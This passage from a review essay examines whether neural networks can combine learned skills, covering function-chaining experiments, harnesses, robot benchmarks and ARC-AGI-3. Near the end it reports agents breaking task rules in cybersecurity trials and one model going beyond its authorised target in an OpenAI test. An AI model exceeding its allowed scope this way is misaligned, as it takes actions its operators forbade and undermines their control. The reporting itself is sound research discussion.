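Errors are also not independent. Suppose a model gets every step right on the easy half of a set of problems and 98% of steps right on the hard half. Its average accuracy per step is 99%, but it will complete 100 steps correctly on all the easy problems and 13% of the hard ones, or 57% overall.

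Dependence can also make things worse. A model that misunderstands a rule will make the same mistake when it tries again, and it may not notice the mistake when it checks. If 1% of steps go wrong and half of those errors are like this, they alone will spoil 39% of 100-step tasks, even if checking catches all the others. Accuracy can also drop as the task goes on. Zhang and colleagues observe that models get worse as their input grows, even when they can solve each part of the task separately. So pⁿ can be too high or too low, and it is more useful to measure how often a system notices its mistakes and whether its accuracy holds up over a long task.

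### Teaching models to chain functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine things it already knows. They wrote 25 functions on strings and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". One removes repeated neighbouring letters and another doubles every letter, so applying them in turn to "hello" gives "helo" and then "hheelloo".

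They began by teaching Llama-3.1-8B what each function does. The model produced worked answers with the definitions available, and they trained it on the correct ones with the definitions removed. They then divided the functions into two groups, trained the model on combinations from one group, rewarding it only for a correct final string, and tested it on combinations from the other.

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
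|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Imitating its own correct answers on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The model trained by reinforcement learning on pairs of functions also solved about 15% of four-function problems, up from 1%. Training on single functions had raised accuracy on single-function problems to about 90% but had not taught the model to chain functions together.

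On problems with one or two functions, Yuan and colleagues found that the untrained model caught up with the one trained by reinforcement learning when both had many attempts. This fits the criticism that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already find with enough attempts. On problems with five functions, however, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024.

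The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training on string functions raised accuracy on three-number problems from about 17% to 35%, although the model had done no reinforcement learning on Countdown. The model had to know the basics of the game already, since a version that had not learned them failed completely.

It is unclear how new the skill was. Before reinforcement learning, over half of the model's responses to three-function problems ignored the combination, often dealing with only one function. The model had just trained on about 116,000 single-function examples, which may have taught it to stop after one. Reinforcement learning might then have partly restored an ability the earlier training suppressed. That would explain the change in the string task better than it explains the gain on Countdown.

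The scores also fall faster than they would if errors were independent. In that case, a score of 64% on pairs would imply 80% per function and 51% for three functions, but the actual score for three is 27%. Several of the functions make the string longer, so later steps are harder. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a result on similar four-function chains that fits this explanation. A model trained on examples of combinations and then by reinforcement learning scored about 50% with all functions and about 61% with only those that keep the string's length unchanged.

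### When reinforcement learning works

In the same experiment, reinforcement learning without the preparatory examples stayed below 3%, even with twice as much training. Kong and colleagues' theory of reusable reasoning modules may explain this result. They distinguish skills, such as sorting a string, from routing, which determines where each result goes next. Supervised examples show skills and routing in working combinations but don't show which parts can be separated. In reinforcement learning, the model tries variations, and the rewards indicate which choices help.

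Suppose a model makes a certain useful choice with probability *p*, that the choice raises its chance of success by Δ, and that its overall success rate is *s*. Among successful attempts, the choice is more common by

p(1 − p)Δ / s.

If the model makes the choice in 10% of attempts, and succeeds in 50% of those but only 10% of the others, then *s* is 14%. The choice appears in 36% of the successful attempts, so rewarding those attempts makes the choice more common. If the model never makes the choice, *p* is zero and there are no attempts with that choice to reward.

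Kong and colleagues tested this with string functions like Yuan's. After supervised training on chains of three, a model solved 4.8% of new chains of four. Adding reinforcement learning on single functions raised this to 14.8%, while adding it on chains of three raised it to 42.6%. Results were best when the two stages of training used different combinations. When the supervised examples left out four of the functions, accuracy on new chains of three after reinforcement learning fell from 55% to 36%. A study of data structures by He and colleagues found the same asymmetry, with training on sequences of operations also improving performance on single operations, but training on single operations improving performance on sequences only a little.

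In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning made models good at separate mathematical skills, often with more than 69% accuracy, but the models rarely solved problems that needed two of these skills together. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the second required the answer to the first. Training on these pairs instead of the original problems raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion.

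Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can create the ability to combine skills or only extend it. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models practised problems with three to five parts. They improved only when their earlier supervised training had included two-part problems, a finding the paper describes as in tension with Yuan's result. The results may conflict less than they seem to, because Yuan's model practised on pairs, which it could sometimes solve from the start, whereas these models went straight to longer problems. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* takes the middle position that reinforcement learning builds reliable strategies only if pretraining has already organised the basic skills into rough procedures.

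In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) tested models on writing programs and found that the ability to combine steps came from supervised training. Reinforcement learning preserved this ability but did not extend it to deeper combinations. A handful of examples without shortcuts was enough to teach it, while ten times as many examples with shortcuts did not teach it at all. This agrees with Pruthi and colleagues' finding that equivalent sequences encourage shortcuts. The reinforcement learning result is harder to reconcile with Yuan's gains on longer chains, unless the type of task explains the difference.

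The learned ability can also be uneven. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, represented Countdown solutions as trees. Their models learned to use more numbers and tree shapes absent from training, but they stayed weak on trees whose right side is deeper, such as a − (b × (c + d)), perhaps because a model writing from left to right must choose the outer operation before working out the inner one. A learner with a fully general rule for combining operations should do equally well whichever side is deeper.

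### Harnesses

All these models keep their working in one growing text, which they must reread at every step. A harness is software that calls a model repeatedly and controls the input to each call. Zhang and colleagues studied a harness called a Recursive Language Model. It keeps a long document outside the model's input, and the model writes code that cuts out pieces, passes them to fresh copies of the model and collects the answers.

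Suppose a model must count how many of 10,000 questions ask about a place. It can write a loop that sends 50 questions at a time to a copy of itself and adds up the results. With 80,000 questions, the program makes 1,600 calls instead of 200, but each call still covers 50 questions. Zhang and colleagues call such a task locally in-distribution, meaning that every call is of a familiar kind even if the whole task is not.

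They trained Qwen3-30B on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. With the harness, its scores on the long versions closely followed its scores in training. Without the harness, it often did better in training but improved less on the long versions. A strategy could also carry over to a different subject. A model trained to find texts with a similar writing style got better at finding similar mathematics problems, because both tasks involve comparing and ranking many documents.

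Transfer was much weaker on eight harder benchmarks that didn't share the structure of the training tasks. The table gives average scores.

| Setup | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| No harness | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| Harness, no extra training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| Harness, reinforcement learning on short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| Harness, reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks | 25.0 | 52.9 |
| Harness, imitation of worked synthetic examples | not tested | 58.5 |

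The harness made the weaker model worse until that model was trained to use it. The best result also needed a good deal of help from another model, Claude Opus 5.5, which studied separate examples of each benchmark, proposed a program for solving it, and built artificial tasks that the same program would solve. The trained model, RLM-27B, therefore learned ways of dividing up these particular kinds of task without having to discover them.

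Zhang and colleagues then took 87 tasks that RLM-27B solved 97.5% of the time when given one at a time, and joined them into chains of four. The model had to solve each task to receive the next, and could try each twice. At the same success rate, it would have completed at least 0.975⁴ = 90% of the chains, but it completed 55%. The 97.5% may be too high because the researchers had picked tasks that the model did well on. Even so, the drop is large enough to suggest that working through several tasks in one text makes each of them harder.

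After training to solve one task and hand the rest to a fresh copy of itself, the model completed 77.5% of the chains. Suggesting this approach in the prompt, without the training, lowered its score to 47%. The untrained Qwen3.8-27B completed 19% of the chains and did worse with either the suggestion or the training, so the method only helps a model that can already solve the individual tasks.

### Does outside structure answer the objection?

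A critic could say that engineers have made networks reliable by surrounding them with the symbol system that the critics said was missing. Fodor and McLaughlin complained that a tensor product doesn't contain its constituents, but written text does, so the next step can use the word "Mexico" as it stands. Code is closer still to Fodor and Pylyshyn's Classical machine, because the computer that runs it applies the same rule to every input. Zhang and colleagues call their own harnesses neurosymbolic.

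Defenders can reply that the network does the part that critics thought impossible. It chooses the steps, writes the program and interprets the results without being given a rule for each problem, and all of this requires understanding a new combination of words. People also use paper for long multiplication, and we don't conclude that they can't think compositionally. If the question is what AI systems can do, the network and its tools should be judged together.

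How strongly a success supports the claim that a network can compose steps depends on which part of the system combines them. In chain of thought, the network carries out every step and uses the text only as memory. Yuan's model learned to apply three functions in turn without an outside program applying them, so its success is evidence about the network. When a model multiplies by running code, the result is evidence that it can choose the right tool, but not that the network itself could multiply. A harness is an intermediate case because code divides the task and collects the answers, while the network works on each piece.

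Who worked out how to divide the task also matters. In least-to-most prompting, the people who wrote the prompts did. Zhang and colleagues' model learned its own way of dividing short tasks through rewards, which is their best evidence for the defenders. But that learning raised Qwen3.8-27B's average on the eight harder benchmarks by only 2.4 points, compared with 12.4 points when it imitated solutions based on programs that a stronger model had proposed. Outside structure helps a system carry out a plan it already has, but storing the pieces of an unfamiliar problem helps little if the model can't find the right way to divide it.

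## Transfer and autonomous operation in unfamiliar environments

The critics' last step is to argue that weak recombination causes failure in the open world. Kitchens, streets and company networks keep producing combinations of familiar things that no training set included, so an agent that handles such combinations badly will keep making mistakes. A person watching can catch them, but an agent working alone has to notice its own mistakes, or it will base its next actions on them.

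Suppose 5% of the situations an agent meets are new to it, and it gets a fifth of those wrong. It then fails in 1% of all situations. Like errors in a long calculation, these failures would ruin most long tasks unless they were caught. The agent would fail less often if it were better at recombining what it knows, but also if it had broader training, which would leave fewer situations new, or if it learned on the job, which would make a new situation familiar the next time it came up. So a failure in the open world isn't enough to show that weak recombination caused it.

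In *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent*, Fu and Sridharan (2026) argue that deep networks respond inconsistently and arbitrarily in unfamiliar situations because the networks use a narrow range of representations. Their agent describes objects by attributes and groups of attributes. If a user who regularly eats oranges in the afternoon asks for a snack after the oranges have run out, the agent can infer a preference for fruit and offer an apple instead of chips. In simulation, it beat systems based on language models at working out which object a person meant, but this is a narrow task, and the attributes came from an existing list that people had checked.

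Even critics don't ask for an agent that can cope with anything. Vítků and colleagues, for example, assumed that the environment's rules stay the same or change slowly enough for the agent to adapt. Within those limits, the agent may still have to do a task it was never trained on, do a familiar task under changed conditions, or work out how a new environment behaves while acting in it. An agent that can do one of these may not be able to do the others. For example, a robot that can load a dishwasher in any light may be unable to load a washing machine.

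### Robots in altered scenes

Researchers can isolate the effect of a changed condition on a simulated robot by altering one element of the scene at a time. LIBERO is a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Researchers use it to test vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Several of these models succeed more than 90% of the time on the standard tasks.

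*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied seven conditions one at a time and measured how often ten of these models still succeeded. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, for two of them and for a version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera.

| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | π₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 |
| Room camera moved | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 |
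| Arm starts in another pose | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 |
| Instruction reworded | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 |
| Lighting changed | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 |
| Background changed | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 |
| Image noise added | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 |
| Objects added or moved | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 |

Moving the room camera and changing the arm's starting pose reduced success the most. A wrist camera travels with the arm, so its close-up view of the soup can is much the same wherever the room camera stands. With a wrist camera, OpenVLA-OFT's drop in success when the room camera moved was roughly halved, so a good part of that failure depends on what the robot can see rather than on how the model represents the task. The wrist camera did not similarly reduce the drop caused by a new starting pose.

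Rewording the instructions did relatively little harm, but not because the models understood them well. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all, its success on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object from the one paired with the scene in training, its success fell almost to zero. For example, the model picked up the alphabet soup when told to pick up the butter. Picking up the butter was one of the standard tasks, so the model failed to combine a familiar instruction with a familiar scene.

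This fits the critics' argument well, but the training data could also explain it. If a scene always comes with the same instruction, the picture alone is enough to determine the right movements, and nothing in training makes the model use the words. The learner whose only red object was also the only round one had the same problem. Training on several instructions for each scene would show whether the model can use the words when the picture isn't enough.

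Several models also seemed to have learned where a target usually is instead of what it looks like. Adding distracting objects to the table lowered their success only slightly, but moving the target lowered it a lot.

### Several changes at once

Critics predict more than sensitivity to change. They also expect a model to do worse on a combination of changes than its results on each change would suggest. Fei and colleagues tested this with OpenVLA-OFT, using 2,000 trials for each pair of changes. Let s₀₀ be the success rate with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one of them, and s₁₁ the rate with both. Their measure of the gap is a covariance, which simplifies to

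Δ = (s₁₁s₀₀ − s₁₀s₀₁) / (s₀₀ + s₁₀ + s₀₁ + s₁₁)².

The gap is zero when a change removes the same proportion of successes whether or not the other change is present. In these trials, the model succeeded 57.3% of the time with the camera moved and 39.1% with a new starting pose. If it succeeds 97.1% of the time with neither change, the new pose removes about 60% of successes. Removing the same proportion from 57.3% would leave 23.1%, but the model succeeded only 19.05% of the time with both changes, so the gap is negative.

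The gap was negative for all fifteen pairs and statistically significant for twelve, but it was small compared with the damage the changes did separately. On average, success fell from 97% to 40%, while multiplying the separate losses would predict a fall to 47%. By this calculation, the separate changes account for nearly nine-tenths of the loss.

If OpenVLA-OFT faced all six of the changes in this experiment at once, it would succeed about 9% of the time, even if the changes did not interact and each removed only its usual proportion of successes. A robot in an unfamiliar home would face many of these changes together.

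Fei and colleagues attribute the gap to entangled representations, but this experiment measured only success. A model that represented each condition separately could show the same gap if its errors added up. Suppose moving the camera shifts the model's estimate of the can's position by 2 cm, changing the lighting shifts it by another 2 cm, and the gripper can tolerate an error of 3 cm. The model will succeed with either change alone but fail with both, because the combined error is 4 cm.

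### What makes robots more robust

Fei and colleagues then built LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark of 10,030 altered tasks. They retrained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 examples with varied camera positions, lighting, backgrounds, image noise, instructions and distracting objects. When the camera was moved, the retrained model succeeded 92.8% of the time, compared with 55.6% for a version trained on ordinary LIBERO data. The retraining examples did not vary the arm's starting pose, and success when that pose changed rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

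This is strong evidence that a lack of suitable data caused most of the failures with moved cameras, though the camera angles in training came within about 5 degrees of those in the test. Experience with one kind of change helped only a little with another. The benchmark changes one condition at a time, so it doesn't test whether training on single changes is enough to handle combinations. In the café example, single changes were enough only for a customer who knew how the prices combine.

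Changing how the model describes movements can also help. Moving ten centimetres left may reach a handle from one starting pose but not from another, while moving towards the handle works from both. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a model that chooses its frame of reference for movements based on what the cameras show. Its largest improvements came with moved cameras and new starting poses. This supports the critics' view that structure matters, because the method separates the purpose of a movement from the position of the arm and helps most where that separation is useful.

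*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) divides the work between a planner, which interprets the instruction, and a controller, which moves the arm. This protected the robot against reworded instructions, as intended, because they affect only the planner. It did not protect against other kinds of change, and success fell to 9.8% when the camera moved.

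The table compares some results on LIBERO-Plus, in per cent. They include two from October 2026, in *RoboSeed* (2026), and *ΔWAM* (2026).

| Model | Camera moved | New starting pose | Lighting changed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4 | 31.9 | 88.7 | 69.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, retrained by Fei and colleagues | 92.8 | 30.3 | 94.9 | 79.5 |
| *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* | 69.7 | 66.0 | 98.3 | about 81 |
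| ABot-M0, tested in *RoboSeed* | 65.7 | 60.8 | 94.9 | 80.0 |
| *ΔWAM* | 60.9 | 96.2 | 86.8 | 87.8 |

The overall 81% is an average of that model's seven category scores, weighted by the number of tasks *DIVA* (2026) lists for each category. The same calculation casts doubt on ΔWAM's 87.8%, because even with a perfect score for image noise, its other six category scores would give at most 83% overall. An earlier comparison of fourteen models in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural* put π₀.₅ first, with 84.6%.

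Even ABot-M0, a recent model, succeeded about a sixth less often on the altered tasks than on the unaltered ones, where its success rate was 96.75%. This drop probably overstates the effect of a typical change, because Fei and colleagues removed altered tasks that most of their models could solve.

The uneven scores are more informative than the totals. Moving the camera and moving the arm both alter the spatial relations between camera, arm and object, so a model with one good representation of those relations should cope with both. But the model that does best with a new starting pose is mediocre with a moved camera, while the retrained model does best with a moved camera and is mediocre with a new starting pose. The models seem to have separate fixes for separate problems. However, they differ in many ways, and *RoboSeed* warns that the categories also differ in difficulty, so comparing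 the models does not establish causes.

### Puzzles designed to be new

The computer scientist François Chollet introduced the first ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to another grid. Every task has its own rule, so memorising rules from earlier tasks should not help.

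ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps this format but requires more steps, for example applying several rules in sequence. People need about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 for the first version. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes ARC-AGI-2 as aimed at compositional complexity. The winning entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

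The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmarks, doubts that all of this progress reflects an ability to handle new tasks. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a developer can have a model generate similar puzzles, check its solutions and train on the correct ones. After the model had trained on millions of these, few test puzzles would be new to it. The foundation noticed that Gemini 3 matched the number 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as the benchmark does, although its prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours. This is good evidence that the model had trained on material about ARC, but it doesn't show how much of its score depended on that training.

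ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64 × 64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The first level of each game introduces the basic mechanics, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar symbols and similarities to existing games. They also wanted the games to differ from one another, and considered two games too similar if one program could play both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined. For example, if each game needed a 400-line program but a single 400-line program could play both, the games would be too similar. Only 25 games are public, and the other 110 are private and deliberately unlike the public ones.

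A player gets a score for each level based on the number of actions. If the human baseline is *h* actions and the player takes *a*, the score is

(h/a)²,

with a small bonus for beating the baseline. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels carry more weight, so a player who completes the first three levels of a five-level game at human efficiency scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40% for the game.

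The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that for each game, at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

### Memory and reasoning in ARC-AGI-3

At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives later scores of 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. All these scores come from the foundation's own harness. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's settings for managing long conversations.

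OpenAI had already traced such a gap to the standard harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and kept only its reply. The harness also dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again on every turn. Keeping the reasoning, and summarising old material instead of deleting it, raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it produced to a sixth of what it had been.

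These comparisons isolate the effect of memory unusually well, because only the harness changes while the model and the games stay the same. With maximum reasoning, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% in OpenAI's. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness even with reasoning set to "none". So Astra could combine the mechanics of these games, and most of its failures in the standard harness came from losing track of what it had already worked out.

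However, memory does not explain why earlier models failed. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with its reasoning preserved, while Astra scored far higher with similar settings on private games that are harder than the public ones. Something else about Astra, perhaps its training or size, must account for the difference.

There is still a dispute about whether a test of intelligence should provide the memory. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists memory among the abilities the games were meant to require, and ARC Prize still thinks a future general intelligence should manage with the notes it chooses to keep. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings available to every customer, but not harnesses built for the benchmark.

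Harnesses built for particular games can make models appear to transfer more of what they have learned than they do. Researchers at Duke University developed one while working with three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of another game from 0.0% to 97.1%, but on a different game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. The foundation concludes that perception and the format of the messages do not limit the models. That follows for the first of these two games, but the zero scores leave the question open for the second.

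Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* makes a similar claim for Opus 5 with the company's own harness. Self-reported scores like this need checking on the private games, because the foundation has shown that a harness can score 100% on every public game just by replaying human moves.

### Explicit parts in Astra's notes

Astra's notes contained the kind of explicit, reusable parts that critics say networks lack. In one game, its plan was "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of two mechanisms. In a separate test where it could run code, Astra played the maze game by writing a program for navigation, then adding one for combat and another for the patrols. As with chain of thought, the parts are in the text and may not be in the network's vectors, but the network selected and combined them.

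It also learned the games from little experience. With OpenAI's harness, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This result is hard to reconcile with the critics' prediction that networks cannot combine new elements while they act.

It is unclear how new the elements of these games were to the models, because Opus 5 and Astra both came out after ARC-AGI-3 and their developers could have trained them on similar games. The Decoder reports that Opus 5's lead over earlier models was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules of a Witness game with common mechanics before its first move, but it scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

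The critics would expect this, and Ning thinks it is consistent with training on genre-specific data. But the evidence comes from a single game and a model older than Astra. ARC-AGI-3 is also far from an open environment, since its games are deterministic and have fixed goals. ARC Prize says Astra's result is not proof of general intelligence.

### Long work without supervision

Agents have completed some long tasks in settings that were partly new to them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Pokémon FireRed and a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. Alberto also repeats OpenAI's claim that Sol autonomously carried out the later training of a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

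Agents are much less reliable on some realistic office and technical work. In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a test of agents in eleven fields, including chip design, finance and law. Each task has an eight-hour limit. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the tasks, and GPT-6 Astra completed 9.6%, according to *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a report on the Turkish technology site Tamindir.

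Astra thus scored nearly perfectly on games that require new combinations of mechanics but failed about nine-tenths of the GDPx tasks. If the games are a fair test of recombination, something other than poor recombination probably causes many of the GDPx failures. The finance tasks, for instance, require the agent to find what it needs among thousands of files. Safety filters also lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra, and Astra came first when SemiAnalysis left out the three affected fields. Every model scored zero in law, which might reflect a shared weakness or very strict marking. Scores for professionals working under the same conditions would help distinguish these explanations.

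Autonomous agents can also fail by doing what they were told not to do. In 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials in GDPx, the models broke at least one of the task's rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Without the safeguards OpenAI adds to its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI designed and ran that test itself, and GDPx suggests agents still break rules in other settings. Neither result is evidence of weak recombination, because an agent may have to combine its skills very well to get into a system it was told to leave alone.

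People also do much of the work before an agent starts. The foundation's paper argues that models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and there is an exact way to check their answers. Collecting the knowledge and building the checks is expensive, as it has been for programming. Human reasoning, according to the paper, is not tied to knowledge of a field. That contrast seems too sharp, since people also reason better about subjects they know. But if the paper is right about models, an agent in an unfamiliar field could fail for lack of knowledge or feedback even if it were good at combining what it knew.

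### Separating the causes

A success rate like 12% does not show whether an agent lacks an ability or uses it unreliably. The agent might always complete the same 12% of tasks, or it might have a 12% chance on every task. Running the whole test twice would distinguish these extremes, because the share of tasks completed in both runs would be 12% in the first case and about 1.4% in the second. For a single task, an agent with a 10% chance of success has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts, so 22 failures suggest that it lacks a necessary ability. LIBERO-Plus runs each altered task only once per evaluation, which makes this kind of comparison impossible.

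Perception is easier to test in simulation, where researchers can give a robot's controller the exact positions of the arm and the objects instead of camera images. If the robot then succeeds from a new starting pose as often as it normally does, poor perception caused the failure, but if its success rate stays low, the problem is in planning or controlling the movement. To test the effect of training data, researchers could train one copy of the model on single changes and another on pairs of changes, using the same number of examples for each and withholding some pairs from both. If the second copy did much better on the withheld pairs, that would mean examples of single changes are not enough for this model.

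A test for missing compositional structure must use parts that the agent has already mastered. Researchers could select robot tasks that a model completes every time under each of two changes, then apply both changes at once. A failure could still come from small errors adding up, so they would also need to vary the size of the changes. If errors add up, small changes should be harmless together, and success should fall gradually as the changes grow. If the model cannot combine the two adjustments at all, it should have trouble even with two small changes, provided that each alone requires it to adjust its movements.

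The same method would work for games. An agent, with its earlier reasoning preserved and the state of the game described in text, would first practice each rule alone until it succeeded every time. It would then play new games of equal length, some with common combinations of those rules and some with unusual ones. If it kept failing only at the unusual combinations, memory, perception and task length could not explain the difference. Researchers could then train it on unusual combinations that were not in the test. If this training made it succeed at the test combinations, its earlier failures came from a lack of suitable experience rather than a fixed limit of neural networks.
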